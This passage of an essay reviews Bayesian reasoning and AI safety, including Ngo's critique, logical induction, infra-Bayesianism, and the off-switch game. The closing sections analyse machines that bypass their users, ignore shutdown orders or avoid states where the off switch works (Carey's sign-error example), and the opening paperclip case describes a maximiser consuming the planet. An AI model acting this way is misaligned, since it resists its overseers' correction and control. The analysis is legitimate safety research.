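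Some of these arguments depend on the machine's probabilities as well as its goals. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine has to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop. It never becomes certain that it has made a million, since a miscount or a hardware fault always remains possible. If it values only having made the right number, recounting always has a slightly higher expected value than stopping, so it goes on to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. A machine that treated a probability of 0.999999 as certainty would stop as intended.

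Burden and colleagues are cautious about the assumption behind this work. Reinforcement learning does train systems to maximise expected reward, so the model isn't arbitrary. But humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, do not obviously maximise anything, which means human-level general intelligence can exist without maximisation.

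## Whether an ideal reasoner tells us about real ones

People reason well enough to do physics without having a prior over every computable universe. Defenders of strong Bayesianism reply that human reasoning works to the extent that it approximates the reasoning of someone who has such a prior. Richard Ngo argued against this reply in *Against strong bayesianism*. He was partly addressing AI safety researchers, who in his view learn less than they think from mathematical models of near-perfect reasoners.

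### A lookup table and a simulator of universes

Ngo starts from Blockhead, a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block about a machine that consists only of an enormous lookup table. Ngo's version stores the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe, so for a million years it would behave exactly like a perfect superintelligence. Nobody could build it. Even at one input bit per second, a table covering the first five minutes would need more than $10^{90}$ entries, and the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. The main problem, though, is that Blockhead does no reasoning, so someone who wanted to understand advanced AI would learn nothing from studying how it works.

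Ngo argues that the ideal Bayesian has the same fault. Its guarantees require its hypotheses to include the true account of the world. Nobody has a high-level language that can describe every way the universe might be, so the hypotheses have to be all possible computer programs, as in Solomonoff induction. To update on a new observation, the reasoner must know what each program predicts at that moment, which means running each program's universe up to the present. An ideal Bayesian is therefore "simulating every logically possible universe", and Ngo doubts that we can learn much about thinking from a different operation that gives the same answers in the limit of infinite computation.

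This is hard to dispute as a description of the ideal. One commenter objected that simulating future worlds feels like thinking, but people imagine only a few worlds and leave out nearly everything in them. The last step needs more argument, because many useful theories describe something very unlike the objects scientists apply them to.

### Alice tries to be more Bayesian

Ngo uses a fictional dialogue to test the advice that people, though they can't be perfect Bayesians, should try to be more like one. Bob, a Bayesian, tells Alice that most of what she considers good reasoning approximates Bayesianism. Alice, who takes him literally, answers that ideal Bayesians don't update on old evidence, so she shouldn't think better of Bayesianism because of good reasoning she has already seen. Bob calls this silly, since ignoring old evidence only makes sense for someone who has worked out all its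 consequences. Alice then offers to think up as many sceptical hypotheses as she can, such as deception by an evil demon, because an ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis. Bob tells her not to waste her limited time. Later she proposes to stop making predictions in advance, because an ideal Bayesian gains nothing from them. Bob objects that she is biased and needs them to guard against rationalising afterwards.

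Bob's answers are all sensible, but he decides which features of the ideal Alice should copy by using common sense about limited reasoners, not Bayes' rule. Copying only some features runs into what economists call the problem of the second best, where meeting one more condition for an optimum can make things worse if you can't meet them all. Each extra demon brings Alice nearer to the ideal in one respect but makes her a worse reasoner. Bob is left mostly with the advice to keep updating and to start from base rates, and Alice points out that non-Bayesian statisticians are keen on base rates too.

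One reader complained that dialogues like this one rarely give the opposing view its best advocate. Another said that asking "what's the prior?" and "how likely is this evidence if the hypothesis is true?" helps people, and that many trained philosophers think only in terms of belief and disbelief. Ngo agreed that degrees of belief are a valuable idea, but he thinks people can defend it on its own merits, without theorems about an unlimited reasoner.

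A third commenter described a large corporation's grammar checker that applied Bayes' rule, though after years of changes nobody there knew it. The commenter reconstructed the calculation and found that it raised two likelihoods to different powers. Engineers had fitted these powers to data, although the rule gives no reason for them to differ. The difference only seemed to help because some of the test data was also in the training data. After the team fixed the test and made the powers equal, the checker got noticeably better. This is good evidence for weak Bayesianism, because the program did multiply priors by likelihoods, so an engineer who knew the rule could spot the fault. But Bayes' rule requires both powers to be 1, and the team settled on a different shared value.

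### Engines, limits and useful fictions

Yudkowsky claims that Bayesian theory explains both the successes and the failures of any approximation, which is more ambitious than Bob's advice. Ngo first quoted a bolder version, that an approximation "works to the extent that it approximates the ideal Bayesian calculation", but replaced it after a reader pointed out that the essay hadn't rebutted it. In the comments he complained that nobody had stated the position in a form that evidence could refute. A defender suggested testing it by trying to outperform the ideal in a case where someone can calculate what the ideal would do. The position passes this test too easily, because for anyone who accepts a given prior, averaging over the hypotheses is guaranteed to have the lowest expected log loss. If some other method wins, the defender can always conclude that the prior was wrong.

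A better defence is one commenter's comparison of Solomonoff induction to the Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine of maximum efficiency. Writing thermodynamic equations on the engine casing won't improve a car, the commenter argued, but a good engine designer should still know about Carnot. The comparison challenges Ngo because the limit Carnot derived from his imaginary engine applies to every real heat engine, even though none operates like his, which reaches maximum efficiency only by running infinitely slowly. For example, an engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can turn at most half of that heat into work.

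Solomonoff's mixture sets a limit on prediction, much as Carnot's formula sets a limit on the efficiency of heat engines. No AI system can have a total log loss, in bits, that is lower than the mixture's by more than the length of the system's own program, however the system works inside. But nobody can calculate the mixture's loss on any real dataset, whereas an engineer can calculate Carnot's limit from two temperatures. A limit on performance is also little help in predicting failures. An engineer can't use Carnot's formula to work out whether a boiler will burst, and questions about AI safety are usually more like that one.

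Another commenter replied sarcastically that Ngo's argument would also rule out thermodynamics, linear approximations and comparing algorithms by their running time on very large inputs. Ngo conceded that he had no general rule for telling useful idealisations from useless ones, and that nobody could have been sure beforehand that analysing running times would work as well as it has. But he argued that no abstraction has yet proved successful as a model of intelligence, and that until one does, it is easy to overrate the available mathematics "because proofs are the only things that look like concrete progress".

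The commenter thought Bayesianism had already proved itself in statistics, robotics and neuroscience. Ngo answered that non-Bayesian methods, particularly large neural networks, did better in most of those applications. The commenter replied that neural networks are useless to a small company with a few thousand data points. That is less true now that a small company can give a pretrained language model a handful of examples of a new task. But this doesn't settle the argument in Ngo's favour, because some researchers think language models learn from so few examples by approximating Bayesian updating.

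A more modest defence uses Bayesian terms to describe agents without making any claim about how their minds work. Economists describe people as having beliefs and preferences without supposing that anyone calculates expected utilities, and a commenter who studies conflict between AI systems wanted to describe those systems in the same way. For example, costly signalling, in which a sender proves something by accepting a burden that an impostor wouldn't, is difficult to state precisely without mentioning what the receiver believes before and after the signal. The commenter also suggested building some systems to fit the Bayesian description, so that in a dispute they could exchange their priors and utility functions and calculate a fair bargain.

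Ngo accepts such models for simple situations, where a modeller can list the states that an agent has beliefs about. In complicated situations, he thinks, most of the explanation comes from how the agent actually thinks. He dislikes the phrase "boundedly rational" because it treats unbounded rationality as the starting point, just as calling animals "boundedly sized" would suggest that biologists should begin by studying infinitely large ones. When the commenter admitted to not knowing where to start without Bayesian tools, Ngo compared this to looking for lost keys under a streetlamp because the light is better there.

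The commenter has the stronger case on strategic behaviour. A bargaining model can correctly predict when two parties will reach an impasse even if it is wrong about how each of them thinks, and researchers can check the prediction. They can't use the model to infer what goes on inside an AI system, but the commenter wasn't trying to do that.

### Where hypotheses come from

Even as a fiction, the ideal reasoner leaves out much of what scientists do. Bayes' rule redistributes probability among hypotheses already listed, but it provides no way to come up with new ones.

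Consider again the statistician who treats the alternating machine's tosses as independent. After twenty tosses, the posterior for the chance of heads is a smooth curve centred on 0.5, and nothing in the update reveals a problem. A working statistician would find the problem by checking the fitted model's predictions. If we draw a bias from the posterior and simulate twenty new tosses, the chance that they alternate all the way through, as the real ones did, is about 1 in 730,000. The model is clearly wrong, and the way it fails suggests replacing it with one in which each toss depends on the one before.

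The statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that the most successful Bayesian work fits hypothetico-deductivism, the account of science in which researchers derive predictions from a hypothesis and try to refute it, much better than it fits the idea that rationality consists of updating. In their view, checking and revising a model are crucial steps, and both "fall outside the scope of Bayesian confirmation theory". They also think the updating view has done practical harm, because some theorists have discouraged model checking on the grounds that it has no place in the framework. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), a collection of commentaries on a book by a critic of Bayesian statistics, traces Gelman's position to Karl Popper, who held that science advances by exposing its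 claims to severe tests.

A strong Bayesian would say that the statistician's list of hypotheses was too short. If it had included strict alternation from the start, with a prior probability of only one in a thousand and the rest spread uniformly over the coin's possible biases, then after the same twenty tosses alternation would be about 1,900 times as probable as all the other hypotheses together. So Bayes' rule works very well once alternation is on the list, but somebody has to think of it first. It is sensible to treat the search for hypotheses as a separate problem and use Bayes' rule to judge the ones found, but doing so gives up the claim that Bayesian inference is the ideal of *all* good reasoning.

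Ngo now considers his 2020 essay not very good. One of his main complaints in its successor, *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (October 2024), concerns the invention of theories. In Bayesian terms, a bit of evidence rules out half of the possibilities. Ngo argues that if every PhD in fundamental physics had contributed even one bit towards unifying quantum mechanics with general relativity, physicists would have finished the job many times over. They haven't, because most of the work is constructing a model that could be right. Solomonoff induction avoids this work by starting with every computable model, which he regards as a different activity from science.

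Ngo also objects to treating hypotheses as simply true or false. Newton's and Aristotle's mechanics are both strictly false, but Newton's is much closer to the truth. Someone who can only assign each theory a probability of being true has to give both about zero. Ngo would prefer to assign degrees of truth to whole models, but admits that nobody has a satisfactory definition of such degrees.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Bayesians can handle Ngo's examples. If someone says a shop is 500 metres away, what matters is how far off they might be, and that error can have an ordinary probability distribution. Vague words can likewise have uncertain meanings. Ngo has since answered that vagueness doesn't follow the laws of probability. If a person gives "the Earth is a sphere" a credence of 0.8 because it is roughly right, they would also need a credence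 of at least 0.8 that the Earth has no mountains, since a sphere has none.

The example isn't convincing, because people who loosely call the Earth a sphere don't mean a perfect one. Wentworth's approach can also handle Newtonian mechanics, by giving a high probability to the claim that it predicts the planets' positions to within some margin. But someone still has to choose the margin and the quantities it applies to, and probability theory doesn't help with those choices.

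### Evidence that everyone already has

Alice's quip about old evidence points to another gap. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, by about 43 arcseconds per century. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity produces the extra rotation, and physicists rightly counted this in its favour. Yet by then the observation $E$ was old news, so $P(E) = 1$. Any hypothesis $H$ with a prior above zero must then also have $P(E \mid H) = 1$, and Bayes' rule gives

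$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)} = P(H)$$

General relativity gets no credit for Mercury. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this objection in 1980.

*Problem of Old Evidence*, a LessWrong entry, describes the usual Bayesian solution as pretending that every hypothesis was there from the beginning and judging each on all the evidence. Abram Demski's *A New Framework* gives a fuller version, in which people approximate Solomonoff induction by searching for good hypotheses, since they can't consider every program. Whenever they find one, they multiply its prior by the probability it gives to everything observed so far, regardless of when the evidence first arrived.

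This is a fair account of what the ideal reasoner would have done, but a human theorist who already knows the data can design a theory to fit it. Solomonoff's prior prevents this by halving a program's prior probability for each bit added, so an extra bit makes the program more probable overall only if it more than doubles the probability of the data. Scientists can't measure the length of their theories, because even an elegant equation needs auxiliary assumptions to predict anything, and these can hide a lot of complexity. They use advance predictions as a substitute, so Bob was right to insist on them. Alice couldn't find a reason for them in the ideal because the ideal reasoner measures length directly.

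The philosopher Daniel Garber suggested that physicists learned a logical fact in 1915, namely that general relativity implied what they already knew about Mercury's orbit. This seems closer to what happened. But an ideal Bayesian could never learn such a fact, because coherence requires it to already know every logical implication.

### Prices for unproved theorems

To use Garber's suggestion, we need a theory of how someone can learn by thinking. A mathematician can reasonably be 90% sure of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone has proved it, and can revise that figure after an afternoon's work without observing anything new. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), by five researchers at MIRI, proposes such a theory. It begins with the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$. If that digit is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is a 7, since a true statement follows from anything,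 so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

Their reasoner runs a market in mathematical sentences:

1. Each day it publishes prices between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price works as a probability.
2. In the background, a slow theorem prover adds to a growing list of proved sentences.
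3. A trader is an algorithm that looks at the prices so far and places orders to buy or sell, which the reasoner has to accept. Traders may think for longer each day, but their running time on day $n$ can grow no faster than a polynomial in $n$, the standard definition of an efficient algorithm.
4. The value of a trader's holdings depends on which sentences are true. A trader exploits the market if, counting every combination of truth values that the proved sentences still allow, its possible net worth never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit.
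5. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader will have risked less than $50 before then and will make 50 cents a day forever after, so this market isn't a logical inductor. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in $A$ at 20 cents and ten in $B$ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the theorem prover establishes "$A$ or $B$", the shares are worth at least $10, even if neither sentence can be proved individually.

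Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any theorem prover. Their proof relies on the fact that for any trader there are prices at which it makes no trades. They combine traders into a single "supertrader", admit more of them each day, and set prices against the combination. The construction requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Otherwise traders could exploit a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, by buying at any price below 50 cents and selling at any other. With continuous orders, there is always a price in between at which they do neither. In the comments on *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Demski similarly defended truth values between 0 and 1, partly because "this sentence is false" can consistently have the value 1/2.

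The ban on exploitation forces every price to settle eventually, because a trader could buy low and sell high forever if a price kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents. It also forces the final prices to obey the probability axioms. For digits of $\pi$ too far along for any efficient algorithm to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve properties that philosophers and logicians have wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They note that they designed for only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten followed from those.

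The ban on exploitation is weaker than the old Dutch book condition, so it allows more changes of mind to count as rational. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* connects logical induction with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's argument, made decades earlier, that beliefs can rationally shift without a new observation to condition on. For instance, someone who saw a convincing proof that P = NP might have no plan for what to believe next and need to think it over. No single shift of this kind is irrational, but it is irrational to keep wavering forever.

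The market also rewards work that an ideal Bayesian doesn't need. The Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on) count certain arrangements of objects. Anyone can find the next one by brute-force counting, but mathematicians still wanted a formula. A logically omniscient reasoner gains nothing from the formula because it already knows every term that follows from the definition. In *A New Framework*, Demski explains that the formula is valuable because a trader that has it can bet correctly on distant terms long before anyone finishes counting.

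Logical induction therefore describes reasoning better than Solomonoff induction does, but it is nearly as far from anything one could build. Its inventors call it impractical. It wastes computation, it has no way to select which questions to work on, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. One can even replace the prices on the first billion days with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad prices can only cause a finite loss. Such a guarantee is no use in a safety argument about a particular system over the next ten years. Ngo suspected in 2020 that his objections also applied to logical inductors, though he was less confident of this.

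### Traders as scientific theories

In 2026 Ngo changed his mind about logical induction. He had dismissed it for assigning probabilities to propositions, like any other Bayesian theory, and then noticed that it also assigns wealth to traders. He now thinks traders behave rather like scientific theories. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to every possible observation, and exactly one hypothesis is supposed to be true, whereas a trader can specialise. A commenter gave the example of the law of conservation of energy, which has no implications for the half-life of tritium and isn't considered flawed for that. (The commenter noted that infra-Bayesianism, which replaces single probability distributions with sets of them, also allows a hypothesis to make no prediction about some observations.) Several traders can succeed at once in different fields, most are not yet under consideration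 at any given time, and a trader gains wealth by being right before the others are.

The comparison fails for Mercury because the price of an established fact is already $1, so a new trader that explains the fact can't earn anything from it. Demski had pointed out that this leaves logical induction worse off than a Bayesian, who can calculate what a new hypothesis would have predicted. Ngo thinks that scientists give old evidence some weight, but less than a successful prediction. This is hard to build into a market because trades move prices. Crediting a new trader for explaining old evidence would seem to require running the whole market again, with the other traders somehow aware that one of their competitors came from the future.

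He lists other mismatches. A trader can make money by noticing that "$A$ or $B$" costs less than $A$ alone, with no opinion about either, but this strategy isn't a theory of anything. When physicists patch a theory, the new version inherits most of the old one's credibility, so traders would need some way to invest in each other or pass on their wealth. Wealth is also a poor measure of truth. If a mostly true theory's money is split among a hundred slight variants, each variant has only a hundredth of the wealth, even though it is as true as the original.

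One commenter doubted that science needs a new ideal. They argued that the ideal is still Solomonoff induction, that scientific practice differs from it because people are bad at judging how complicated a theory is, and that old evidence misleads people only because they don't notice how many special assumptions a theory needed to fit it. The commenter would therefore assume that scientists can measure complexity only very imprecisely, and judge logical induction by how well it handles those errors. Another reader replied that simplicity has no value in itself. Statisticians penalise complicated models because such models tend to predict new data badly, and in 1977 Mervyn Stone proved that a standard penalty for complexity is equivalent, with enough data, to testing a model on observations left out when fitting it. If the aim is predictive accuracy, one could measure it directly.

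The noisy-ruler model explains why scientists value advance predictions without using traders. But it explains much less about how theories are invented, because it still assumes an ideal reasoner who never has to invent one.

A more technical objection concerns the traders' wealth. The published construction gives each trader a budget that caps its losses, but according to one commenter, the reasoner's division of the money is arbitrary, and practically any division gives the same guarantees. The reasoner also has to keep computing every trader it has admitted, however badly that trader has done. If this is right, wealth in a logical inductor is only a device used in the proof and can't measure how far to trust a theory. The commenter recommended bounded rational inductive agents instead, a related design in which hypotheses bid for the right to make decisions. A hypothesis that runs out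 of money can't bid, and the agent stops computing its recommendations.

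## Bayesian learning when no hypothesis is true

Solomonoff induction avoids leaving out the truth by considering every computer program. Any learner that people can build considers far fewer hypotheses, and usually none of them is exactly true. Statisticians call this misspecification. Bayes' rule still produces a posterior, which normally concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence, so the learner becomes certain of something false. KL divergence here is the average extra log loss from predicting with that hypothesis rather than the true distribution.

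### Two wrong biases for a fair coin

Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two biases, 0.4 and 0.7, and starts with equal probabilities on both. Each tail doubles the odds in favour of 0.4, because 0.6 is twice 0.3, and each head multiplies them by 4/7. The KL divergence from the fair coin is 0.020 nats for 0.4 and 0.087 nats for 0.7, so the evidence for 0.4 grows by about 0.067 nats per toss on average. If 100 tosses give 50 heads, the odds are

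$$\left(2 \times \tfrac{4}{7}\right)^{50} \approx 800 \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of a hypothesis that is false. Luck matters a lot at this stage: 45 heads would make the odds about 400,000 to 1, and 55 heads would leave them at 3 to 2. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, though, they are about $10^{29}$ to 1.

The learner's forecasts get worse as well. Before the first toss, it averages the two biases and gives heads a probability of 0.55. It ends up at 0.4, twice as far from the true probability, and its expected extra log loss per toss rises from 0.005 to 0.020 nats. If someone offers it 55-cent tickets that pay $1 on tails, it will buy them and lose an average of 5 cents per ticket.

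As with the alternating machine, the posterior doesn't reveal the problem, but a model check would, because a coin with a bias of 0.4 has less than a one in a billion chance of giving 500 or more heads in 1,000 tosses. Any safety proposal that relies on a posterior, including Scientist AI, has to deal with this possibility.

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews a justification for Bayes' rule that doesn't need a true hypothesis. Of all the distributions $q$ that one could put over the hypotheses, the posterior is the one that minimises

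$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim q}\left[-\log P(D \mid h)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

The posterior is therefore the best compromise, on this measure, between fitting the data and staying close to the prior. But the first term is the average of the hypotheses' separate losses, not the loss of their averaged forecast. A learner who kept two thirds of its probability on 0.4 and one third on 0.7 would forecast heads at 0.5, which is correct. Bayes' rule moves the learner away from this mixture because it scores each hypothesis separately, and neither predicts well alone.

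More data usually corrects a poor prior over the right hypotheses, but as Jewson notes, it generally can't fix a misspecified model. The posterior's width can also be wrong. Suppose a clerk enters every toss twice, so that eight heads in ten tosses become sixteen in twenty. A learner who treats the entries as independent gets a posterior with a standard deviation of 0.087, when the ten actual tosses justify 0.12.

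### Slower updating

The learner with two biases at least settles on the better one. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found that Bayesian learning can fail to do even that. They generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, $x$ was a random number between −1 and 1, and $y$ was noise centred on zero. On tails, $x$ and $y$ were zero. In one version, the learner fitted polynomials, from a flat line up to degree 50, and wrongly assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere.

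The best hypothesis on the list is the flat line $y = 0$. It is closest to the truth in KL divergence and has the lowest squared error, and the prior gave flat lines substantial probability. Yet as the data grew, the posterior moved to more and more complicated models, which predicted badly.

The seemingly easy points at zero cause this. Wiggly curves that all pass close to the origin differ elsewhere, so their averaged forecast is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, like the real noise. No single curve with constant noise can match that. The average therefore has a better log loss than the flat line, even though the individual curves are worse at predicting $y$. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that this is fine for someone who cares only about log loss. The problem arises when people use the posterior for another purpose, as most do.

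Their remedy is to update more slowly, by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ called the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(h \mid D) \propto P(h)\,P(D \mid h)^{\eta}$$

Setting $\eta = 1$ gives Bayes' rule, and at $\eta = 0$ the learner never updates its beliefs. The clerk's double entries show why a value in between can be right, since $\eta = 1/2$ undoes the duplication. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method chooses $\eta$ by going through the data in order and measuring how well hypotheses drawn from the posterior predict each new point. It scores the hypotheses separately, so errors that would cancel if the predictions were averaged still count. With 100 data points in the polynomial example, it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. It also did nearly as well as ordinary Bayes when the model was correct. Standard non-Bayesian methods, including some forms of cross-validation, had trouble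 with the same data, so the problem isn't unique to Bayesian methods. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often it arises outside simulations.

Slower updating does little to help the learner with two biases. With $\eta = 0.4$, the odds after 100 tosses are about 14 to 1 instead of 800 to 1, but more tosses still make the learner certain of 0.4. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) shows more generally that when the ordinary and slowed posteriors both settle, they settle on the same hypotheses. Choosing the learning rate $\eta$ is also hard. One recent proposal picks the value whose predictions pass a model check, but *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in the standard linear model with Gaussian noise, this check can't distinguish one learning rate from another.

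### Planning for the worst case

In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed as part of a research programme on AI alignment, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set. It values each plan by its expected result under the distribution that is worst for that plan, and chooses the plan with the highest value.

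For the coin, one such hypothesis is that the chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7 and may vary from toss to toss. This is true of a fair coin, although it leaves the exact chance open. A ticket that pays $1 on tails is then worth 30 cents to the agent, so it refuses to pay 55 cents for one. It also refuses to pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, even though, with a fair coin, that ticket would have earned it 5 cents on average.

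Hypotheses of this kind can leave most of the world undescribed. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes a family in which each hypothesis gives one recommended action per situation and predicts only that, if the agent takes it, the immediate reward plus a value for the next situation will average at least a certain amount. The hypothesis predicts nothing about other actions. The ability to leave things undescribed matters for an agent that is part of the world it is trying to predict, since it can't contain a full model of that world.

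Updating is complicated because the worst distribution depends on the whole plan. An agent that conditioned each distribution on what it saw, and then looked for the worst case afresh, might abandon a plan it had just judged best. To prevent this, infra-Bayesianism attaches a weight $\lambda$ and a constant $b$ to each distribution $\mu$, so that a plan with return $f$ scores

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

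When an observation rules out some possible histories, the update adds the return expected in those histories to $b$, so that return still counts. If the set has only one member, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working agent of this kind. In the main experiment, an agent chose repeatedly between two levers, which gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 lever also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agent assigned a probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent planned for whichever kind of world was worse. Regret is how much less reward an agent could expect than one that knew the true world.

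| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was equivalent to pulling the worse lever 99 times. This is a large loss, though perhaps worth accepting when the catastrophe is irreversible. The experiment also tests bad priors more than missing hypotheses, because the Bayesian agent's prior included risky worlds but gave them low probability. Infra-Bayesianism still needs at least one of its sets to contain the truth. Designers can widen the sets to make this more likely, but if a set is wide enough, every useful action has a terrible worst case. So far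 the agent handles only one-step decisions with a few possible outcomes.

### The off-switch game

The most important unknown for a powerful AI system may be what people want. A system that maximises a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and colleagues at Berkeley proposed building machines that try to satisfy a person's preferences while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are. They call the interaction between the person and the machine an assistance game.

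Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed the simplest case. A machine is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. The person knows $U$, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. A rational person allows the action when $U$ is positive and switches the machine off when $U$ is negative, so deferring earns whichever is larger, $U$ or 0. This is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, and taking averages gives

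$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

Deferring is therefore at least as good as either alternative, and strictly better if the machine thinks $U$ could be positive or negative. For example, suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

| Machine's choice | If $U = +10$ | If $U = -20$ | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
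| Defer | +10 | 0 | +6 |

This result is elegant because the machine leaves its off switch alone without needing a special rule to do so. A machine that plans for the worst case would also defer, since the inequality holds for every distribution in its set.

### People who make mistakes or know less

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$ regardless of $U$, deferring in this example has an expected value of $6 - 14\varepsilon$. Deferring remains the best option until the person's error rate reaches about 43%, which seems reassuring.

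However, a more confident machine stops asking at a much lower rate of human error. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant deciding whether to book someone a hotel. The booking's value $U$ is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking an infallible person is worth 40.5. If the answer is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$, asking is worth $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$, so the assistant books without asking once it believes the answer would be misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. People mishear questions and misreport their own preferences at least that often.

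Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had anticipated this trade-off. If the machine's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and a correction is a decision that overrides the machine's own best guess. Uncertainty makes the machine defer, provided the person is more likely to approve better actions. Confidence in either direction works against deferring. This is sometimes what we want: their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers can't just make the machine very uncertain either, because it then becomes bad at choosing what to propose.

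Neth argues that errors undermine the reason for the design, which was to spare programmers from having to write down exactly what people want. A machine with any reasonable uncertainty was supposed to defer. But once the machine allows for misleading answers, whether it defers depends on its prior over what people want, which is presumably just as hard to get right. The fact that the machine values information doesn't help, because at an error rate of 2%, the assistant would be willing to listen to the answer but would book the hotel whatever the answer was.

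An infallible person may still lack information that the machine has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give an example in which an assistant has some code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

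| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the best machine defer less often.

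In this example the machine bypasses the person for the person's own benefit, so the result isn't alarming in itself. But it does mean that a machine's failure to wait doesn't prove its goals are wrong, and that giving a machine the same goals as people isn't enough to make it always wait.

### When the prior leaves out what people want

All of these calculations assume that the machine's uncertainty covers the person's real preferences. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines a case where it doesn't. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for the assistance game.) In Carey's example, an action is worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the person, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In a tenth of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the machine maximise $2 + 52\theta$ instead.

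The faulty machine values the action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing it learns about $\theta$ can change its choice. If the person orders it to shut down, it treats the order as evidence about $\theta$ and carries on. When $\theta$ is 1, the person loses 50. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. The most the person can gain from the game is 2, so they would do better not to play.

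Carey then hard-codes the machine to obey shutdown orders. The person can now ask for the safe alternative and shut the machine down if it disobeys, which earns 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine avoids the state in which the button works if it can. Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small module that engineers can verify separately, and that the machine should have no incentive to remove it even if its prior and reward function are wrong.

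AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe mistakes subtler than a sign error that arise when a machine infers preferences from behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In their simulation, someone has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One learner assumes that people choose optimally apart from random slips. After six days of delay, it assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finally does the work, the learner infers that the whole sequence was mostly random, and its estimate returns almost to where it started. A learner that also allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to the person not caring.

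They also imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 days correctly, while a model that includes the real goal but gets two days wrong predicts only 98. The hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence is the one that best predicts what the person does, and it can be completely wrong about what they want.

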